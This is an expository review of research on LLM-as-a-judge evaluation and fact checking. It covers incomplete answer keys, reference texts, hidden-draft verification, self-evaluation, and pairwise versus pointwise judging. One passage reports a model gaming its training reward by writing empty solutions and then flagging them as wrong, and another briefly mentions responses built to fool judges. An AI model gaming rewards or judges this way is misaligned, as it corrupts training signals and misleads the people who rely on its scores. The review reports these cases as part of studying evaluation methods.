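Extra material could also influence the people whose marks serve as the standard. After the graders for the Open Proof Corpus had marked several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them summaries by o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

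To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. As a precaution, they still left the summaries out of the experiments in which o4-mini chose the best of several proofs.

This check is reassuring but not very sensitive. If the summaries helped graders find real errors, agreement with o4-mini could have risen without any bias. The problems and models also changed during the project, which could have hidden a shift in either direction. A stronger test would be to show graders summaries for a random half of the proofs and have another expert grade all of them without summaries.

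The same concern applies to ProofBench, whose experts could consult an AI-generated judgment before choosing a mark. If that judgment swayed them, the LLM judges' agreement with the experts would look better than it should.

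## Fact checking with an incomplete key, a source text or a hidden draft

An accurate key can still cause wrong verdicts if it leaves out other correct answers. In the swapped-key experiment, Lee and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming one reference answer per question for simplicity, though they noted that some benchmarks list several. The problem is hard to avoid in ordinary fact checking, because a question may have several good answers and two faithful summaries of the same article may share almost no sentences.

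### Correct answers missing from the list

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen compared graders with human annotators who judged whether short answers to general-knowledge questions were factually correct. Each question came with a list of accepted answers. A judge that relied on these lists wrongly accepted 5 of 624 responses and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete.

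A later test used 998 responses from EVOUNA, a dataset whose labels record whether each response agrees with the list. Two annotators, who did not see the list, looked up the facts and labelled 400 of the responses. From the annotators' labels, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the responses labelled incorrect in EVOUNA are correct, and that about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong.

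Some lists were out of date or too narrow. For "What is the largest city in Ohio?", the list had Cleveland and a misspelling of it, but Columbus is now larger. For the Australian home of the comic character Dame Edna Everage, the list had Moonee Ponds, so the judge marked "Melbourne" wrong, even though Moonee Ponds is part of Melbourne. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end.

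A response that matches the list is wrong only if the list contains a wrong answer or the judge wrongly reports a match. A mismatch has more possible causes, since the response may be wrong or the list may be incomplete, outdated or more specific than the question requires. Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are correct, the list covers 85% of those, and 3% of the wrong responses match a wrong answer on the list.

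| | Matches the list | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 595 | 105 |
| Wrong responses | 9 | 291 |
| Share correct | 98.5% | 26.5% |

The figures in the example are invented, but in the EVOUNA test 98% of responses that matched the list were correct. A mismatch is weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as models improve. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time, about three quarters of the mismatches would be correct responses.

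Longer lists would help, but gaps in a list are hard to notice. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging one word at a time than at listing every word that fitted. From the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to the largest, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

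When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer lists, reviewing models noticed wrong entries six to seven times as often as omissions. A reviewer can see a wrong entry in the list but has to think of a missing one. In a deployed system with 43,227 graded items, omissions in the answer keys outnumbered wrong entries by ten to one. These results are for models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 noticed omissions nearly as often as wrong entries when a simple rule defined the set of correct answers, but few factual questions have such a rule.

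### Letting the judge look beyond the list

Since models judge single answers better than they write complete lists, a grader could accept answers that match the key and investigate only the rest. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that works this way. Retrieved facts raised judges' scores for the 26 wrongly rejected answers described earlier, but the key had failed on all 26, so these cases show the benefit at its largest.

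FactForm first has a language model write Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condense the results into a short note. Because the searches do not draw on the response, a false claim in it cannot steer them towards pages that seem to confirm it. The judge then fills in a form. A match with the list earns full credit, regardless of the note. If there is no match, the judge relies on the note, and if the note does not settle the matter, it usually uses its own knowledge. A false statement about the thing asked lowers the score in every case.

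The table shows results on the new EVOUNA responses, which each grader scored between 0 and 1. False acceptance is the average score of wrong responses, and false rejection is the average of 1 minus the score for correct responses. Balanced error is the mean of the two.

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct/incorrect judge, list only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
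| Correct/incorrect judge, list and note | 0.006 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Five-point judge, list only | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Five-point judge, list and note | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.059 | 0.115 | 0.087 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

The retrieved facts helped every judge, but FactForm did better without them than the ordinary judges did with them, so much of its advantage probably comes from its procedure. The ordinary judges' instructions limited them to the evidence in the prompt, while FactForm's judge could accept an unlisted answer based on the model's own knowledge.

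This freedom also made FactForm more lenient towards wrong responses than the correct/incorrect judge. For a question about which number on the Beaufort scale means a gale, the list had 8, but the note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm passed the response "9". FactForm's advantage also depended on the judge model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than the ordinary judges' on the responses they had all scored. Feng and colleagues accept that a complete and current list is hard to improve on.

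Gaps in a list can also make a model look overconfident. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, two models stated how likely each of their answers was to be right. The researchers compared these raw figures with several adjusted versions and chose whichever best fitted the grades. The grades came from exact string matching, which missed 48 of 115 correct answers, so adjustments that lowered the models' confidence fitted better. Under a rule that withholds any answer below 80% confidence, the chosen adjustments would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

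### A reference summary beside the article

Nobody could list every acceptable summary of a news article. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the AI company Hosho, tested whether one good summary helps a judge to check another. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 632 sentences from 310 news summaries for factual errors. Human annotators had found errors in about half of the sentences. The judge saw the summary alone, or with the article, a human-written reference summary, or both.

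| Material beside the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error. A judge that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 0.51, and this judge did hardly better without the article. Giving it the article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding a correct reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. The judge caught more errors with both texts than with the article alone, but only because it flagged far more sentences, both with and without errors.

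Kumar and colleagues attribute the false rejections to what summaries leave out. Suppose an article reports the cost of a new bridge, its opening date and a protest by residents. The reference summary mentions the cost and the date, while the summary under review mentions the cost and the protest. Both are faithful to the article, but a judge that compares them will flag the protest as unsupported because the reference doesn't mention it. A proof that uses an unfamiliar method can lose marks in much the same way.

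The judge could have looked up the protest in the article, which was also in the prompt. But Kumar and colleagues found that a judge with both texts behaved more like one with only the reference than like one with only the article. Their interpretation is that the judge often didn't check the article because comparing two short texts of the same kind is easier than finding the right passage in a long one. A prompt explaining that the reference is just one acceptable summary might reduce the damage, but the experiment did not compare such prompts.

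An unrelated source text caused false rejections too. In a test on answers written from retrieved passages, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer when given no passages, 7.5 when given the right ones and 20.9 when given passages from a different item. A complaint counted if the judge made it in any of three runs, which inflates all three figures. The judges of Krumdick and colleagues, by contrast, mostly ignored an unrelated key. The task may explain the difference, because a judge checking whether a source supports an answer's claims will find no support in an unrelated text.

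A more capable judge did not make up for a missing source. Three judges, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8, checked 1,100 claims from another collection. Their balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

### Questions with one right answer

On questions with a single answer, a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 in the test on 500 answer pairs described earlier.

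Part of that gain is mechanical, because the correct answers repeated the reference. The judge wrongly flagged 4% of them when it had the reference and about 15% when it had the background knowledge. Kumar and colleagues consider the made-up answers a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88.2% of those with the reference and 85.0% with the background knowledge. By these figures, about three quarters of the reference's lead comes from the correct answers.

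The gain may also look large partly because the starting point, 0.645, was low. That judge saw both the question and the answer, and flagged 54% of the correct answers. When it saw only the answer, it flagged 20% of them, and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.790. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and use that as a reference, but this is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording. Nobody can properly check an answer without knowing the question, so the 0.790 also suggests that something in the style of the made-up answers gave them away.

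### Which results depend on how complaints are counted

The judge of news summaries wrote its complaints in free text, so the experiment had to match each complaint to the sentence it was about. The main results use a generous method, in which a small language model does the matching. A strict method counts a match only when the sentence overlaps with text the judge quoted.

The 82% figure comes from the generous method. Under both methods, balanced accuracy was only about 0.01 lower with a reference summary alone than with no material at all. False rejections also rose, but the increase was within the margin of error under the generous method and barely outside it under the strict one. It is safer to conclude that the reference summary alone didn't help than that it did harm.

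The choice of method mattered more on a dataset of answers written from retrieved passages. When the judge received the passages, the share of errors it found rose from 65% to 91% by the generous method but fell from 95% to 92% by the strict one. The results on single-answer questions do not depend on either method, because the judge just labelled each answer.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the conditions with a reference twice more on the news summaries and on the single-answer questions, and the figures hardly changed, so chance variation in the judge's output is an unlikely explanation. But the evidence on summaries comes from one judge and one set of articles. The single-answer test was also exploratory, whereas they wrote down their predictions for the summaries before running those conditions.

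### Chain-of-Verification and the hidden draft

A model that checks its own work may have neither a key nor a source, only the draft it has just written. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested whether it should see that draft during the check. Their method has four steps. Asked to name some politicians born in New York City, the model:

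1. writes a draft list, which includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg;
2. plans questions to test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?";
3. answers those questions (Chicago, New York and Boston);
4. writes a final list without the names that failed.

The variants differ mainly in the third step. In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step variant, it answers all the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The factored variant gives each question its own prompt, so one answer cannot influence the next. The last variant, factor and revise, adds a step where the model compares each answer with the matching claim in the draft before writing the final version.

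Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, an early open-weight model, on four tasks. The first two columns show precision, the share of listed names that were correct. The third shows F1 on questions with several short answers, and the fourth shows the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic checker found to be supported.

| Method | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Several-part questions | Biographies |
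|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint (draft visible) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored (draft hidden, questions separate) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor and revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved the result on all four tasks. A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, and it tends to repeat what is already there. In the joint variant, the question about Clinton's birthplace comes after a list that gives New York as her birthplace, which makes "New York" a more likely answer. When the draft is hidden, the model has only the question and what it learned in training.

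When asked separately, the model often answered correctly about facts it had got wrong in its draft. Only about 17% of the names in its draft Wikidata lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly.

A question can reveal a draft's claims even when the draft itself is hidden. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. The factored variant's precision on the Wikipedia category lists was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions.

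Some of the improvement came without hiding the draft. On the Wikidata lists, the joint variant achieved well over half of the best variant's gain. On biographies, the largest single gain came from the explicit comparison in factor and revise, which requires the model to see the draft's claims again. The draft therefore seems to do harm while the model is recalling facts, but the model needs it afterwards to find contradictions. The list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the small differences between the two-step and factored variants mean little.

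The two-step variant improved precision by cutting the wrong names in the average Wikidata list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, although it is more than a third of the correct names. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a more extreme case, an editing model called EFEC that made answers better supported by evidence but preserved their original intent only 16% of the time. The survey recommends reporting how much of the supported content survives a revision as well as how many claims gain support.

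### Wrong drafts and newer models

A wrong draft can mislead even current models that reason at length before answering. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven reasoning models on problems in maths, science, code and puzzle solving. The prompt included one or two wrong solutions and told the models to verify each one before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20% compared with a fresh attempt, and it still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong.

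In one puzzle, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Models that saw a wrong draft did not simply copy it, but their solutions were closer to it than solutions written without it.

Wrong drafts hurt the strongest models much less. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 maths competition, one wrong draft lowered gpt-oss-20B's score from 51.9% to 18.8%, GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. Hiding the draft therefore probably matters less for a frontier model than it did for Llama 65B. However, all of these tasks required reasoning, and a model can correct a mistake in algebra more easily than a wrongly recalled birthplace.

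### VeriFY: training a model to ask itself again

Chain-of-Verification needs several model calls for every answer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trained small models to check themselves and to decline a question when the check fails. Their method, VeriFY, builds each training example in five stages:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A stronger model writes a verification question about the same fact.
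3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the verification question and answer in view but not the first attempt.
5. A judge compares the two answers to the original question. If they agree, the example ends with the answer, and if they conflict, it ends with a statement that the model does not know.

In one example from VeriFY, a model is asked who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and it answers Eisenhower. Asked which leader held office in the year the strip began, it answers Truman, and it repeats Truman when asked the original question again. The example ends with a refusal even though Truman is right, because VeriFY uses the second answer to detect doubt, not to correct the first.

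Many of these examples contain false statements, which the model might learn as facts. Altinisik and colleagues therefore left false answers out of the training objective. The model still reads them as context and learns how to respond to them, but it is not trained to produce them.

On trivia questions, one version of VeriFY cut the share that Gemma 2 9B answered wrongly from 22.0% to 10.0%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. Knowledge probing, a simpler method that trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong, reduced wrong answers to 6.9% but also reduced correct answers to 64.3%. VeriFY was less selective on unfamiliar questions that require combining facts from several documents, where the model withheld about 18% of the answers it could otherwise have given correctly.

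Verification questions that simply rephrased the original question had the highest F1 for both models tested, though their lead over the next best type was only about one point. If the model has named Toronto as the capital of Canada, a rephrased question asks which city is the official seat of the national government. Other types repeat the claim, for instance by asking when and why Toronto was chosen. The advantage of rephrasing agrees with the result on yes/no questions in Chain-of-Verification.

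It is unclear how much of VeriFY's success comes from hiding the draft answer during the check. Altinisik and colleagues hid the drafts only while building the training examples. A trained model writes the whole check in one pass, with its first answer in view, much as in the joint variant of Chain-of-Verification. Altinisik and colleagues did not train a comparison model on examples written with the draft visible. They also discarded every example in which the second answer agreed with a wrong first answer.

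### How much a disagreement proves

When a question has only one right answer, a response that contradicts a correct key must be wrong. When it has several, a match is still strong evidence that the response is right, but a mismatch is weak evidence of an error until the judge has checked other sources. This would explain why a correct reference helped on single-answer questions and did so much harm on news summaries, although the two tests also differed in text length and in how the judge reported errors. VeriFY's check has the same limitation. If a model is asked twice to name a politician born in Boston, it could give two different correct names, and the rule would treat them as a conflict. Altinisik and colleagues avoided such cases by using only questions with a well-defined reference answer.

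A check's agreement with a response is better evidence that the response is correct when the check did not start from that response. FactForm searches for facts using only the question, and the better variants of Chain-of-Verification answer their verification questions without seeing the draft. Only Chain-of-Verification directly compared fact checks with the draft hidden and visible, so most of the evidence for independent fact checking comes from an old model.

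An independent check also needs good information. Kumar and colleagues had a small model revise its answers after a separate judge criticized them. When the judge lacked the background information, the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, about the same as when the model was just told to revise. With that information, Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge raised the share only to 78%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by about 16 points. Hiding the draft cannot supply missing information. If a model has firmly learned that Toronto is the capital of Canada, it will give that answer whether or not it can see its draft.

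## Judges shown several candidate answers at once

Chain-of-Verification hides a doubtful draft while a model checks the facts. The opposite approach is to show the judge several unverified candidate answers so that it can compare them.

### A model reviews its own samples

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question several times, at a setting that makes its answers vary, and then estimated the probability that one of those answers was true. In the basic version, the prompt contained only the question and that answer. The other version added five of the model's own samples. When the question was who the third US president was, the prompt listed these "brainstormed ideas":

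- James Monroe
- Thomas Jefferson
- John Adams
- Thomas Jefferson
- George Washington

The prompt then offered James Monroe as a possible answer and asked whether it was true or false.

The list considerably improved the estimates on all the short-answer tasks (trivia, arithmetic and story completion). The gain was smaller for computer programs and for worked solutions to school maths problems.

A list can help by reminding the model of a better answer and by showing how often each answer came up. Here Jefferson, the right answer, appears twice and Monroe once. Long programs are rarely identical, so a model can't count repeats as easily, which may be why the gain was smaller for programs.

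In another test, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which became the correct choice whenever the replaced option had been the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Adding up to 20 worked examples did not help.

A judge with the same habit would pick a winner from a list of wrong answers, even when the prompt allows it to reject them all. Its choice would show which answer it found most plausible, but not whether it thought that answer was true. When asked only whether one given answer was true or false, the largest model gave mostly accurate probabilities. These models were not trained to follow instructions, and current ones may use "none of the above" more readily.

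### Choosing an answer and knowing whether it is right

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared choosing from a list with scoring answers one at a time. PaLM-2 and GPT-3 each wrote four answers to every question in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model then either chose the best answer from a lettered list or judged each answer separately, and the highest-scoring answer won.

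The table gives each method's accuracy and calibration-AUC, in per cent. Accuracy is how often the chosen answer was right. Calibration-AUC is the chance that a right choice has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | PaLM-2: accuracy | PaLM-2: calibration-AUC | GPT-3: accuracy | GPT-3: calibration-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from the list | 58.3 | 53.2 | 72.2 | 48.0 |
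| Choose, with "none of the above" added | 58.1 | 72.6 | – | – |
| Score one at a time | 59.1 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 48.5 |
| Score one at a time, candidates visible | 59.0 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 51.4 |
| Choose from the list, then score the choice alone | 58.3 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 |

With PaLM-2, choosing from the list yielded about as many right answers as scoring did, and with GPT-3 it yielded more. But PaLM-2's confidence in its choice was almost useless for predicting whether the choice was right. Ren and colleagues give two reasons. If every answer in the list is wrong, the model still has to choose one, and it can give that answer a much higher probability than the others. If several answers are right, the probability is split among them, so the model's confidence in its choice can be low even on a question it reliably answers correctly.

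Adding a "none of the above" option and treating its probability as a sign of doubt raised PaLM-2's calibration-AUC from 53.2% to 72.6%. This can work even with a model that almost never picks the option. Suppose a model gives "none of the above" a probability of 5% when the list contains a right answer and 15% when it doesn't. It would never pick the option, but the higher probability would still indicate that the right answer was missing.

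Ren and colleagues found that showing PaLM-2 the other candidates while it scored one answer lowered its calibration-AUC from 73.8% to 68.8%. This seems to contradict the results of Kadavath and colleagues, but Ren and colleagues had removed duplicate answers, so PaLM-2 could probably no longer see which answer came up most often. Showing the candidates raised calibration-AUC by about three points for GPT-3, and for PaLM-2 on summaries of Reddit posts, but these scores stayed close to 50%.

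### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

When the aim is to pick the best of several responses, a judge can read them in three ways.

| Method | Responses in each prompt | Calls for eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One | 8 |
| Pairwise | Two | 28 |
| Listwise | All eight | 1 |

Eight candidates form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls. A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons, but it assumes the judge's preferences are consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles seem fairly rare. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) found that judges' preferences among three solutions were consistent in 89% to 98% of cases.

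*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on AI agents that type commands into a computer terminal. At each step, the small model TMAX-9B proposed eight actions, and a judge picked one to carry out. The agents attempted each of 98 tasks three times.

| Judge | Method | Runs that succeeded | Judge's output per run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single proposal) | – | 50.0% | – |
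| TMAX-9B | Listwise | 51.0% | 600 |
| TMAX-9B | Pointwise | 52.4% | 7,000 |
| TMAX-9B | Pairwise | 54.8% | 125,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Listwise | 68.0% | – |

With TMAX-9B as the judge, pairwise judging did best, but it beat pointwise judging by only 7 runs out of 294, which could be chance. It also produced about 18 times as much text, even with a tournament that cut the comparisons from 28 to between 22 and 25. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the success rate far more with a single listwise call per step. For these agents, the judge's ability mattered more than the number of responses it saw at once.

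### Where comparison helped

Showing judges pairs of responses had a much larger advantage in *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether judges notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one conversation, a user insists on an online-only degree, later says a hybrid one would be fine, and then asks for recommendations. The right response includes hybrid programmes, and the wrong one still rules them out.

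Across 403 such pairs, five judges preferred the right response 89.0% of the time when they saw both. When they rated each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the right one the higher rating in only 63.0% of pairs.

The separate ratings were better than this suggests, because another 35.9% of pairs were ties and the judges rated the wrong response higher in only about 1% of pairs. If a coin toss decided the ties, separate ratings would pick the right response 81% of the time. Comparison therefore helped mainly by breaking ties.

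Liu and colleagues warn against reading the 89.0% pairwise score as evidence that the judges could tell whether a single response was right. When the judges had to classify each response by itself, Kimi K2.5 recognised 66.5% of the wrong ones, the highest rate among the four judges with published figures, but it also marked 24.6% of the right ones as wrong. A judge that sees both responses can check the points where they differ, which a user with just one response can't do.

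Ties are also a problem when a model grades its own code. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write 16 solutions to a problem and pick one by scoring them from 1 to 10, either separately (pointwise) or in pairs (pairwise). On one problem, only 4 solutions were correct, but the pointwise judge gave 12 solutions full marks and picked one that was too slow for large inputs. The pairwise judge picked a faster, correct solution. On another problem, the pointwise judge gave the only correct solution 8 and a wrong one 10, while the pairwise judge ranked the correct one first.

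These examples were selected, but the average results also favor pairwise selection. On a set of programming contest problems, it raised the accuracy of the model GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate fixes for each of 300 reported problems in real software projects. It solved 33.3% of them with pairwise selection, 28.3% with pointwise selection and 26.3% when it submitted its first fix. Pairwise judging can use more calls, but it also did better when Singh and colleagues gave both methods the same number of calls.

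Showing a judge several answers at once can improve its marks as well as its choices. In *MENLO* (2025), Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues asked eight judges to mark responses in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone. All eight agreed more closely with human graders when they saw and marked two responses to the same prompt together. GPT-4.1's marks agreed with the human marks on which response was better, or that the two tied, in 59.2% of pairs, up from 41.7% when it saw one response at a time. On average, seeing a second response without a mark helped judges more than seeing three marked examples.

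However, the human graders had also seen the two responses side by side. If seeing a poor response made them more generous to a mediocre one, only a judge that saw the same pair could reproduce this. Part of the gain may therefore come from showing the judge what the graders saw, a problem that also affects tests in which judges and graders share an answer key. The judges also remained weakest at grading factual accuracy about local matters, where a second response of unknown quality is a poor substitute for a source.

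### Where comparison did worse

LLM judges tend to favour long responses and an authoritative tone. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that this bias was stronger when judges compared two responses than when they scored each separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a similar result when assertive, wordy or sycophantic text was added to responses to MT-Bench questions. Although the prompt told the judges to assess only how well each response followed its instructions, their preferences flipped much more often when they compared pairs than when they scored responses separately.

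Some of that steadiness may come from the coarseness of the scale. If two responses both get 8 out of 10, a small bias may be too weak to change either score, but it can still determine which one a judge picks when comparing them directly. The same is true of a small difference in quality, which is why separate scoring produced so many ties in the test by Liu and colleagues.

Judges comparing answers can also pick a winner when the answers are almost equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored two sets of responses out of 10. The sets' average scores differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was statistically significant. When shown the responses in pairs, the same judges still picked winners, and on many questions with nearly equal scores they often changed their pick when asked again.

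Guan and Du found another case in which judging in pairs did worse. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write eight solutions to each of many problems in maths, chess and other subjects, and tested several ways of choosing one. In one method, five judges each looked for a particular quality, such as logical soundness, and approved or rejected every solution separately. In another, a judge chose the better of two solutions five times, with no particular quality to look for.

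Separate approval did better in nine of ten combinations of model and problem set. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GPT-5.2 scored 78.0% with separate approval and 69.3% with general comparison.

Only the separate judges had specific qualities to look for, so this test does not isolate the effect of comparing solutions in pairs. When Guan and Du gave the same five qualities to judges that compared pairs, the AIME score rose to 82.7%, and pairwise judging beat separate approval in every combination. Specific criteria therefore contributed more than comparison in nine of the ten cases, although the two worked best together.

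The results may conflict because putting two responses side by side draws a judge's attention to whatever differs between them. Liu and colleagues matched their pairs for style, completeness and detail, so the main difference left was the error. When the responses differ in length or tone, a judge may notice that instead of the error. Pairwise evaluation is therefore safer if the responses are similar in style, which is hard to arrange when they come from different models.

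Jeong and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them. This improved results on a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and on MT-Bench it beat pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each response on its own. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites research in which responses written to fool a judge succeeded more easily against pointwise scoring.

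### The effect of order and neighbours

A judge with position bias prefers a response because of its place in the prompt. Guan and Du measured this by showing each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. GPT-5-mini picked the first response 32% to 36% of the time when it compared solutions by GPT-5.2. It picked the first 68% of the time when it compared solutions that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote for problems from a Harvard–MIT maths tournament. The same judge can therefore favour either position, so a fixed correction would not work.

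The usual control for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the candidates swapped, and keep only the preferences that agree. Liu and colleagues found agreement in 90.5% of pairs. Swapping stops either position from having an advantage on average, but it doubles the number of judgments and gives no verdict when the two conflict. In those cases, Guan and Du chose between the answers at random.

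Position bias is harder to control in lists than in pairs. Eight responses can appear in 40,320 orders, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* describes the bias as stronger in lists. But it doesn't always reduce accuracy much. When Ren and colleagues averaged PaLM-2's choices over all 24 orders of four answers, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 58.3% to 58.9%.

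Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove contrast effects, in which a response's mark depends on the quality of the one shown with it. An essay worth 3 out of 5 might get a 4 beside a very weak essay and a 2 beside an excellent one. Exaggerating the difference does no harm if the judge only has to say which essay is better. But if the pass mark is 3, whether the essay passes depends on which essay it is shown with.

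Grading responses in pairs may create a contrast effect, in which a response scores lower beside a better one and higher beside a worse one. The size of this effect is unknown. Measuring it would require grading the same response in both settings, but *MENLO* always showed each response beside the same other response.

### Lists with no right answer

In the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Krumdick and colleagues, every pair contained one right response and one wrong one. Accuracy on such pairs measures how well a judge tells right responses from wrong ones, but not what it does when both responses are wrong.

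On hard questions, a list of candidates often contains no right answer. When GPT-5.2 wrote 16 solutions to each of 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, all 16 were wrong on 72% of the questions. The tournament still produced a winner every time, but the winner was right on only 15.3% of questions, so beating 15 other solutions was weak evidence of being right. When the list did contain a right solution, a right one won a little more than half the time.

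Guan and Du let each judge answer "no preference", partly because two solutions may be equally wrong. If no judge has a preference, one of the two advances at random. This option stops judges from inventing a difference, but the tournament still selects a solution even if all of them are wrong.

Singh and colleagues had a different problem with pairs of wrong solutions when they trained a model to write solutions and compare them at the same time. The model could earn rewards by writing empty solutions and then recognising them as wrong. They therefore left such pairs out of the comparison training, so the model got no practice at rejecting both solutions in a pair.

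A simple safeguard is to use the list only to choose an answer, then score that answer by itself. In tests by Ren and colleagues, this raised the calibration-AUC of both models without lowering their accuracy. A system can also compare these separate scores across questions, because they don't depend on how good the other candidates were, and can withhold a chosen answer if its score is low.

### When the samples share a mistake

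Suppose a model trained on text from early 2023 is asked five times which planet has the most known moons, and it answers Jupiter four times and Saturn once. A judge that treats this list as a vote will mark the response "Saturn" wrong, although it is correct. The four Jupiter answers all repeat the same outdated information, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

In a larger example, a model writes five answers to each of 1,000 questions, and each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. On 800 of the questions, the model gives the right answer in 80% of its samples. It has a misconception about the other 200 and gives the wrong answer to those in 80% of its samples.

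| | Questions | All five answers right | All five answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misconception | 800 | 262 | Under 1 |
| Misconception | 200 | Under 1 | 66 |

When all five answers agree, they are right in 262 of 328 cases, or 80%. The model's overall accuracy is 68%, and a judge that treated the five answers as independent would calculate a 98% chance that they were right:

0.68⁵ / (0.68⁵ + 0.32⁵) ≈ 0.98.

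More samples would not fix this. Even if 20 answers agreed, they would be right only 80% of the time, because the model repeats its systematic errors as consistently as its correct answers.

False majorities also occur in practice. On 150 AIME problems, the most common of GPT-5.2's eight answers was correct 66.0% of the time, while the tournament with five specific qualities picked a correct solution 82.7% of the time. So on at least 25 problems, the vote chose a wrong answer even though the list contained a correct solution. A few of these votes may have been ties, which Guan and Du broke arbitrarily.

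In one chess test, GPT-5.2 had to complete a move by naming a valid destination square. A single answer was right 57.3% of the time, but the most common of eight answers was right only 52.7% of the time. Shared mistakes may not be the only reason for the drop. A piece can often move to several squares, so right answers may split the vote and let a wrong one win.

The gain that Kadavath and colleagues found suggests that seeing its own samples helps a model's judgment more often than it hurts. But that gain is an average over many questions. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, the list will tend to support the wrong answer, and those are the questions where a grader most needs help.

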